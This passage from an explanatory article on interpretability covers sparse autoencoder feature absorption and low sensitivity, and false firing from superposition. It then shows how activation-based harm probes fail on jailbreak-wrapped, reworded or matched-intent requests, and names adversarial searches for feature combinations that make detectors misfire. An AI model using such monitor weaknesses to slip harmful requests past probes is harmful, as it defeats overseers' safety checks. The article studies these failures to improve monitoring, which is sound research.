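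The comparison is weaker in another way, because the pressure that produces shortcuts is also missing. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a classifier can use any pattern that separates its classes, without representing anything else about a cow. A language model has to predict text about cows in barns, on beaches and in nursery rhymes. An SAE has to reconstruct the model's activations on all this text, and an entry for grass would be a poor substitute for an entry for cows. Large text collections are also far more varied than ten camera locations. An SAE can still merge two things that nearly always occur together, since one entry uses less of its limited budget than two. But it gains nothing by replacing a concept with a sign of it if the two often occur apart.

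Mismatches also need different fixes. Biologists have to retrain a classifier that turns out to recognise places, whereas a feature labelled "cow" that turns out to respond to pasture only needs a new label.

Researchers may not notice the mistake, though, especially if the network has learned a shortcut. Suppose a chatbot refuses requests because of certain words, as in *DeShortcut-Align*. An accurate SAE might contain a feature for those words, and a labelling model could easily call it "harmful request", as in the violent-vocabulary example. The feature would describe the network correctly, but researchers relying on its label would miss the shortcut.

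## Why does a feature stay silent on clear cases of its label?

The X-ray and camera-trap networks went wrong on unfamiliar inputs because they had learned something other than what their labels described. An SAE feature can fail to activate on an ordinary word that clearly fits its label, even when the network has learned the concept and the label describes most of the feature's other cases. In the best-studied example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short". This happens because of what SAE training rewards.

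### The training objective

An SAE has two parts. For each token, the *encoder* reads the network's activations, a list of numbers x, and gives every dictionary entry a value. This value is the activations' score along the entry's encoder direction, plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. The *decoder* then multiplies each entry's decoder direction by its value and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, give the basic training objective as

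loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the entries' values. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. The penalty pushes the SAE to describe each token with few entries, which tends to make the entries easier to interpret. Every decoder direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny values and very long directions. Some newer designs, such as TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and simply limit how many entries can be active at once.

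Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ.

### When one feature becomes several

If researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described this *feature splitting* in 2023.

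*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a harmless example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who labelled the first "starts with L" would find it silent on "London", but a more precise label would remove the mismatch. Together the two features still cover the whole concept, and for some purposes a pair is more useful than a single feature.

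To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single most useful SAE feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They counted any rise above 0.03 from an added feature as a split. For "L", the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01.

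Splitting can't always produce a feature for each narrower concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a feature in a basic SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all active has no holes or dents. Suppose that texts about poodles lie at positions 2 and 4 on a line, and a text about another breed lies at 3. Any such region that contains both poodle texts also contains the other one, however large the dictionary is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting doesn't always solve the problem, especially when one concept is a special case of another.

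### How a general feature loses a case

Suppose a network has a direction s for "starts with S" and a direction w for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The activation is s on "sun" and s + w on "short", because "short" also starts with S.

An SAE with one entry for each direction reconstructs both words perfectly. On "short", both entries have a value of 1, so the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.

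The SAE can lower its penalty by changing the "short" entry's decoder direction to (s + w)/√2, which is halfway between s and w. Dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. With a value of √2, the entry contributes √2 × (s + w)/√2 = s + w, which is again a perfect reconstruction. If the "starts with S" entry is zero on this word, the penalty falls to √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

These encoder directions produce the right values, with no added constants:

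- "Starts with S" entry: s − w
- Combined entry: √2w

On "sun", the first entry scores (s − w)·s = 1 and the second scores √2w·s = 0. On "short", the first scores (s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second scores √2w·(s + w) = √2.

| Word | Separate entries: "starts with S", "short" | Sum | With a combined entry: "starts with S", combined | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
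| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. The general feature is silent on "short" because the more specific feature has taken over its contribution. The general feature's decoder direction is still exactly s, so someone who checked only that direction would wrongly conclude that the feature represents "starts with S" without exception.

The saving applies only to occurrences of "short", so the average loss falls by 0.59λ times the share of tokens that are that word. The reduction may be tiny, but the reconstruction is just as good, so nothing offsets it. The SAE needs an entry for "short" to get this saving, and larger dictionaries have room for more such specific entries.

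### The proof and the toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for any pair of directions like these. In their proof, a number δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The general entry's encoder direction is s − δw, and the specific entry's decoder direction is w + δs. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p is the share of tokens with both properties and q the share with only the general one, the average sum of the values is

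p(2 − δ) + q

This falls as δ rises, provided p is above zero. With complete absorption, the sum on "short" is 1 instead of 1.41, because the proof allows the specific entry's decoder direction to be longer than 1. If that length must be 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, and gradual training could get there this way. But the proof compares only SAEs of this form, so it can't show that training will reach absorption.

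In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four entries on artificial activations built from four directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second direction could appear only together with the first, the feature for the first went silent whenever the second was present.

Absorption can also be partial. In another experiment, the strength of the general direction varied from input to input. The general direction's feature had a value of 1 when the direction appeared alone at its usual strength, but only 0.22 when the specific direction was also present. When both were present and the general direction's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature was silent. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. An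 SAE with a limit on active entries instead of a penalty showed the same pattern, since using one entry instead of two leaves room for another.

A strong penalty can remove the specific features instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an SAE that pays λ for each active entry, whatever its value. Suppose an input contains k members of a family, such as apples and bananas, and each member's direction is the shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. One entry per fruit costs λk. A single "fruit" entry costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

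λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, the optimal dictionary has a feature for fruit and none for apples. (Confusingly, the paper also calls this absorption.) In simulations, the switch came within 15 per cent of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings, and trained TopK SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16.

### The word "short" in a real model

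Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, because it has a clear right answer for almost every word. Their prompts gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word to test whether those activations encoded the first letter. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries.

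No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active entries per token, the letter features tended to have high precision but low sensitivity. With many active entries, the features tended to miss fewer tokens but fire wrongly on more.

One feature at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on the other S-words in a test prompt but silent on "short". A second feature, active on variants of "short", had a decoder direction only slightly aligned with the S probe, about a fifth as much as the first feature's. But its value on "short" was about five times the first feature's value on the other S-words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

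To test whether this affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues used *ablation*, which means setting one feature to zero and measuring how the output changes. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the part of the feature that pointed along the S probe and then repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the network's activations contained the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put it in the "short" feature instead of the S feature. An accurate label for the S feature would have to list this exception and every other one.

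They then automated the search:

1. Find the feature, or group of split features, that best represents a letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, find the feature whose ablation most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter. Count the token as a case of absorption if this feature's effect is clearly larger than any other's and its direction has some alignment with the probe.

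The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate varied widely between letters and SAEs, with no obvious pattern across layers. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries per token.

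Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They think the method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information and cases where the main feature is weakly active instead of silent. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it produces its answer.

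A few exceptions like "short" are easy to miss. If a feature is silent on an arbitrary 5 per cent of S-words, it still has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of being active on all of 20 randomly chosen ones. The derivation also applies to concepts other than spelling. If a network had a direction for harmful requests and a larger dictionary gained an entry for poisoning, the "harmful request" feature could go silent on the question about the relative's tea.

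### A score for absorption

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. Instead of ablating features, they measure how much each one adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. Let M be the total from the letter's main features and A the total from the other features that contribute. The score for a token is

A / (A + M)

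If the main feature adds 0.2 and the others add 0.6, the token's score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A token scores 1 if absorption is complete and 0 if the main features account for all of the letter information in the activations. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Without ablation, the score can't show that the model uses the absorbed information. The default settings also count every other feature that adds anything along the probe's direction, however little, so some of the score may come from slight overlaps between unrelated directions. A score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the main feature is silent on 10 per cent of words.

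Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on seven SAE designs with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 entries. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. Over the same range, automated interpretability scores generally improved. A researcher who chose a dictionary by how well a language model could describe its features would therefore tend to pick a larger one with more absorption.

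### What Matryoshka SAEs gain and cost

A *Matryoshka SAE* contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, which favours putting general features in the smallest one.

In the "short" example, suppose the small dictionary contains only the "starts with S" entry, while the full one also has an entry for "short". If the general entry is active, the small dictionary reconstructs s but misses w, so its squared error is 1. If the general entry is silent, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its error is 2. Silence therefore still lowers the full dictionary's loss by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the small dictionary's error. If the two reconstructions count equally, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive λ is enough.

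In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores at the usual sparsity levels of 40 to 200 active entries per token. They also did best on several tests of whether different concepts have separate features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with the same number of active entries. Above 200 active entries, they were often no better than other designs. Results on tests of specific concepts, including absorption, were quite different in the much smaller Pythia-160M model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to weaker representations of things like spelling in small models.

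Another option is to use the same direction for each entry's encoder and decoder. Absorption depends on a mismatch between the two, since the general entry encodes with s − w but decodes with s. If both have to be s, the entry scores s·(s + w) = 1 on "short" and stays active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses such tied weights and notes that they can prevent absorption, though they may make the reconstruction worse.

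### Silence on texts that look the same

The absorption tests require a concept with a known answer for every token. Few concepts meet that requirement, but the sensitivity measure of Tian and colleagues needs only examples that activate the feature.

For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short passages that activated it. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a sample that favoured stronger ones. They gave all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for new passages with the same common traits and as much variety. They left out any description of the feature because, in early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate it. The automated descriptions were sometimes too general.

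The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Only 82 of the well-described features, about six per cent, were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence that a feature misses few cases.

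A feature might stay silent because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a poor imitation of its examples, so Tian and colleagues had human annotators check the texts. Each of 102 trials showed real examples for a well-described feature and one more passage, which was a generated text that had failed to activate the feature, another real example, or a text generated for a different feature. The annotators didn't know which kind of passage they were rating. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones, and rated only one failed text "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other features "weakly related" or "unrelated". One of the researchers helped with the annotation, and the samples are small, but the results make poor imitations an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

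A feature sometimes stays silent because of where the relevant words appear in the text. Generated texts were more likely to fail to activate a feature when the words meant to activate it came near the beginning, with little context before them. Eight well-described features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think this might be the reason for three of them.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. It was higher when more entries were active per token. Both trends held after adjusting for how often features were active. Absorption would produce the same trends, but the study didn't test whether it caused them. A feature could also miss a passage because it represents something narrower than what people see in its examples. Sensitivity fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs from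 SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, so reducing absorption apparently doesn't solve the whole problem.

These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own examples after those examples were cut to short passages. These filters removed 51 per cent of features in the dictionaries with 65,000 entries and 79 per cent in those with a million. For the SAEBench dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the filter for shortened examples and 0.98 after it. The lower figure is partly an artefact, since a feature that needs a long context may well be silent on a short imitation. But the higher figure covers only common features that a few words can activate, and a feature for something like deception may need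 much more of a conversation.

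## Why does a feature fire on inputs unrelated to its label?

A feature can also fire on text unrelated to its label, the opposite of the mistake on "short". Sometimes the label is wrong. Even a feature with a good label can fire falsely, because networks store features in overlapping directions, and several unrelated features can together push the activations along its direction when that feature is absent.

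### More features than dimensions

A layer with 1,000 activations per token can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and language models seem to need many more features than that. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 activations per token but predicts each next token from a vocabulary of more than 128,000.

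*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained how the extra features could fit. The *overlap* of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The number of directions that can all have overlaps close to 0 with each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for using such directions to store more features than there are dimensions.

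The cost is *interference*. To find out how strongly feature i is present, a later layer or a probe scores the activations along its direction, vᵢ. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j, the result is

reading of i = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. If feature i is absent, aᵢ is 0 and the whole reading is interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

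When a network represents five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31. If one neighbour of an absent feature is present at strength 1, the absent feature's reading is 0.31. The network can remove this by subtracting a constant from each reading and setting negative results to zero. If both neighbours are present, the reading is 0.62, and about 0.31 survives the subtraction, so the feature fires falsely. But when each feature appears independently on 10 per cent of inputs, two particular neighbours appear together on only 1 per cent, so the network can represent three extra features with only rare errors. Superposition is never worthwhile in a purely linear network, because it can't set negative readings to zero.

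### How small overlaps add up

In larger networks the overlaps are smaller, but there are many more features. Suppose the features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A typical overlap is then 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose feature i is absent and counts as active when its reading is above 0.5, and n other features are present at strength 1. Their contributions to feature i's reading partly cancel, so the interference is typically about 0.032 × √n.

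| Other active features | Typical interference | Chance of false firing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5.7% |
| 250 | 0.5 | 16% |

Having 250 active features is plausible, since Templeton and colleagues reported averages of up to 300 per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, most real features would differ in strength.

A few features can push feature i above the cut-off if their overlaps with it are all positive. Sixteen features that each overlap with it by +0.032 contribute 16 × 0.032 = 0.51, which is enough. A random set of sixteen would exceed the cut-off only about once in 26,000 tries. But if the network stores a million features, about 160,000 of them overlap with feature i by at least 0.032, so someone looking for a bad combination has many features to choose from.

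Training reduces interference only where it occurs in the training data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest thinking of ordinary training as minimising the average interference over that data. If sixteen features never appear together there, the interference they would cause together adds nothing to the loss, even if each feature is common. For example, a user might ask for a tax form rewritten as a Welsh sea shanty with emoji. The network may have learned to handle each of these elements, but training has not constrained how the combination affects the "harmful request" feature. Most unusual combinations would still cause little net interference, because random contributions tend to cancel.

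### Attacks that exploit overlaps

Adversarial examples are a good place to look for interference, because an attacker can search for combinations of features whose interference training didn't reduce. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks, allowing changes of up to 10 per cent of the average input's size. Networks with superposition were more than three times as vulnerable as one without it, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations, such as non-robust features.

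Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features appeared. Networks with rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable to attack. Superposition and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs reduced both. In the networks they compared, average interference was about half as high with this training. Some networks were harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters too.

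Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study ResNet18, an image classifier. The strongest adversarial attack raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351 in the last stage they measured, but by only 10 to 40 per cent in earlier stages. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, an SAE trained on ordinary photographs might behave oddly on altered ones for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could measure superposition in a real network only indirectly and could not change it to test its effect.

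Stevinson and colleagues made a more precise prediction. Their toy inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. To make it answer "class k" when the correct answer is class j, the best small attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

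where vᵢ is the direction of the class that the evidence supports. The attacker therefore changes the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with j or k, simply because their directions overlap with them. The true answer is known exactly, so the researchers could check that class j still had the most evidence after the attack.

A standard search method that didn't use the formula found nearly the same attacks as the formula predicted. The cosine similarity between the changes it found and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random changes. Attacks made for one network worked on another between 5 and 98 per cent of the time, and worked more often when the two networks had arranged their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers, most of which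 they had built with a deliberately narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

### Interference in a language model

The connections between features can also contain interference. If two layers store their features in superposition, a feature in one layer will have some connection to unrelated features in the next. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections *interference weights* in their informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They compared two toy networks with different random starting values, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were consistently positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

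Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an interference weight in a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter transformer trained on real text. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to follow the token "IN" with "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" was to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It did very little harm because other parts of the model lowered the score of "utions" or raised the scores of likelier tokens. Its effect on the output was about a thousandth that of the most influential connections from "IN".

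This was part of a general pattern. Turner and colleagues represented the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss, which had been about 3.3 at the end of training, by about 0.01. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most influential helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. They point out that training puts little pressure on a model to correct connections that barely affect its output. These effects are averages over the training text, and the study didn't test whether the harmful connections matter more on unusual text.

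The evidence from large language models is thinner. Anthropic researchers had noticed many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence for it. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, though they say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

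### Overlaps that are not random

The example with 1,000 dimensions assumes random directions, but training doesn't arrange them randomly. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that usually appeared together ended up at right angles where possible, which kept them from interfering. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. When two groups of ten related features shared ten dimensions, the directions within each group were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the groups. Ordinary inputs would therefore cause less interference than the random calculation suggests.

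But this arrangement puts the largest overlaps between features that never occur together in training, so an input that does combine them has the most interference. Much of it would be negative. If two features point in opposite directions and both are present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 1 = 0, so neither fires. Structured overlaps may therefore cause more missed firings than false firings.

Networks can also filter out interference, as the pentagon network did, but a stronger filter makes them miss more cases in which the feature is present. In the random example with 250 active features, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the chance of false firing from 16 to about 2 per cent. It would also make the network miss about two-thirds of the cases in which the feature is present at a strength of 0.8. Gorton and Lewis add that an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer, so small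 errors that get past one filter can build up.

### When the label or the SAE is at fault

A feature sometimes seems to fire on unrelated inputs because its label is wrong, not because of interference. For example, a feature labelled "weather forecasts" that also fires on opinion polls and betting odds may represent estimates of how likely something is.

A second network might help to distinguish a badly labeled feature from interference, since a feature with a real meaning should appear there too and fire on the same odd inputs. The test isn't decisive, because two networks could share the same interference. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues arranged their features similarly when they had similar training data.

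Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature can also cover large regions with no data, because a basic SAE entry is active on everything beyond its flat boundary, however far away. If harmful requests score between 1 and 2 and ordinary texts score below the cut-off, a strange text that scores 40 will count as a harmful request, although it resembles neither group.

False firing can also come from gaps in the SAE's training text. If that text contained no Welsh, the SAE may have no entry for Welsh grammar, but the network may still have a direction for it. If this direction is present at strength 5 and has an overlap of 0.2 with the encoder direction of an entry labelled "harmful request", it adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to that entry's score, which may be enough to activate it.

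The dictionary can also reflect patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. Legal disclaimers, for example, may form a tight cluster in the activations only because they use the same words, and giving them an entry helps the SAE reconstruct them with fewer active entries. The entry's label could be accurate about the texts but misleading about the network, which may never treat disclaimers as a group. This may be why even SAEs trained on networks with random weights get good label scores.

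Ablation is the obvious way to check whether a feature matters to the model, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it can make an accident of SAE training look important. Many language models have a few activations with enormous values, which often barely change with the text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variation. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of features, even if each feature points partly in other directions, as long as those other parts cancel out. Removing one feature stops them from cancelling, which damages the model's predictions.

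In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, removing only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. When they trained SAEs without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features had a match.

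The problem appeared in large models, including Llama 3.1 70B, though Gemma 2 was largely free of it. Delisle and Tan compared directions and did not study labels. A labelling model would probably still label such a feature, but the feature could be active on a text because of one SAE's random starting values, whatever the text was about.

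## Do labels for harm and other abstract concepts hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A simple rule can check whether a word starts with S, but no such rule exists for harm, which depends on what someone wants and why. To test a label like "harmful", researchers collect harmful texts that look innocent and innocent texts that look harmful, then check whether the feature still tells them apart. Results range from nearly perfect to useless, depending largely on which texts the researchers used to build the detector for that feature.

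### A probe that passed

Smith and colleagues ran their harmful-intent study on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they combined some harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The combined prompts still counted as harmful even if the model answered. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

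The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had another 1,014 from the same sources. The 3,850 off-distribution examples came from other collections and included jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not appear in training, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the off-distribution ones. The SAE features did worse:

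- The best single feature could not separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training set.
- Groups of about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to cope better with new data, because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

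Besides correcting the question-mark problem, Smith and colleagues removed other formatting differences between the two collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They presume that without this cleaning, the linear probe would have learned those differences too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### What the SAE's failure means

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations:

- *Harmful intent may not be a simple concept.* Even a perfect SAE might have no small group of features that matches the way people labelled these prompts.
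- *The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.* Its features could be distorted versions of the concepts that the network uses.
- *The SAE may lack some of the concepts.* A probe would then have to approximate them with whatever features exist.
- *The SAE may represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones.* A probe limited to a few features would have no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

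They suspect a mixture of causes. Better training might fix a distorted or incomplete dictionary, but it would not help if the network has no simple concept of harmful intent. What counts as harm also depends on the judgement of the people who label the prompts, which makes it surprising that a linear probe did so well on new collections.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find clear and complete concepts, because even with a perfect SAE, a small group of features might not beat a linear probe on new data. He thinks it tested a more general idea, that a classifier does better on new inputs if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use.

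In a reply, the DeepMind side noted that the team's pessimism about SAEs also rested on other failed applications and on known defects such as absorption and low sensitivity. The size of the gap still mattered. It suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the network's concepts or because the SAE was poor.

A reader commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that the SAE might have found a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. If half of the texts are harmful and the feature is active on half of them, the feature and the label disagree on one text in a hundred. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour. The general should study that idea to predict what the troops will do, but it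 is less useful for getting them to behave honourably in the usual sense.

By this argument, interpretability researchers should study the near-copy, and a poor score on human labels would not count against the SAE. The reader proposed testing whether features predict the model's own behaviour, such as refusals, which would be a better test of what a feature represents in the network. But a company that wants an alarm for harmful requests still needs to know about the one text in a hundred, and it can't tell from a 0.98 correlation whether those texts are borderline cases or requests for poison.

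### Other harm probes did much worse

Not all harm probes have done as well as the linear probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven chat models, each time using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on familiar data but between 0 and 43 per cent on new datasets of harmful requests. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4 to 0.4 per cent, so it classified almost every harmful request in the new dataset as harmless.

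To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes therefore relied heavily on how the requests were phrased. Some of the replacements were strange (the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes"), which may have made the test harder than necessary.

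When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time, so the probes had missed a distinction that the models could make.

Narrower labels have similar problems. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for particular kinds of harm. Many of the highest-scoring words were relevant, but others were harmless, such as "say" and "top". Even a basic label like "user" can be unreliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models' internal representations of who is speaking depend more on how a text reads than on its marked source.

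### The same topic with different intentions

A harmful request and a legitimate one can be about the same thing. For example, someone may want to analyse a malicious program after a break-in, or adapt it for another break-in. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can separate such requests. Language models wrote pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

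Schwarz built probes for five chat models from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests, and set each cut-off to catch about 95 per cent of another 100 harmful requests. The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. On that set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught all 70 harmful requests but also flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate ones.

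The probes still ranked most pairs correctly, scoring the harmful request higher in 58 to 65 of the 70. But a single cut-off can misclassify requests even when every pair is ranked correctly. If the two requests in one pair score 9 and 7, and those in another score 6 and 4, any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful request at 6 also flags the legitimate one at 7. Choosing new cut-offs using labelled pairs still left an average error rate of 23 to 33 per cent.

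By contrast, other types of probe flagged at most 21 per cent of the legitimate requests but only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

The activations contained more information than these probes used. For three of the models, classifiers that Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. However, classifiers that used only the words and characters of the requests reached about 0.955 after the same kind of training, and activations added no clear benefit. The language models that wrote the pairs may have left clues in the wording, so these results are weaker evidence that the classifiers recognise harmful intent.

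Schwarz's probes do much better on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". They wrongly flagged at most 1.2 per cent of these prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent. Two probes with the same label can therefore have very different disagreement sets. Someone who tested Schwarz's probes only on XSTest would have concluded that they distinguished harm from harmful-sounding words, and would have missed the problem with the matched pairs.

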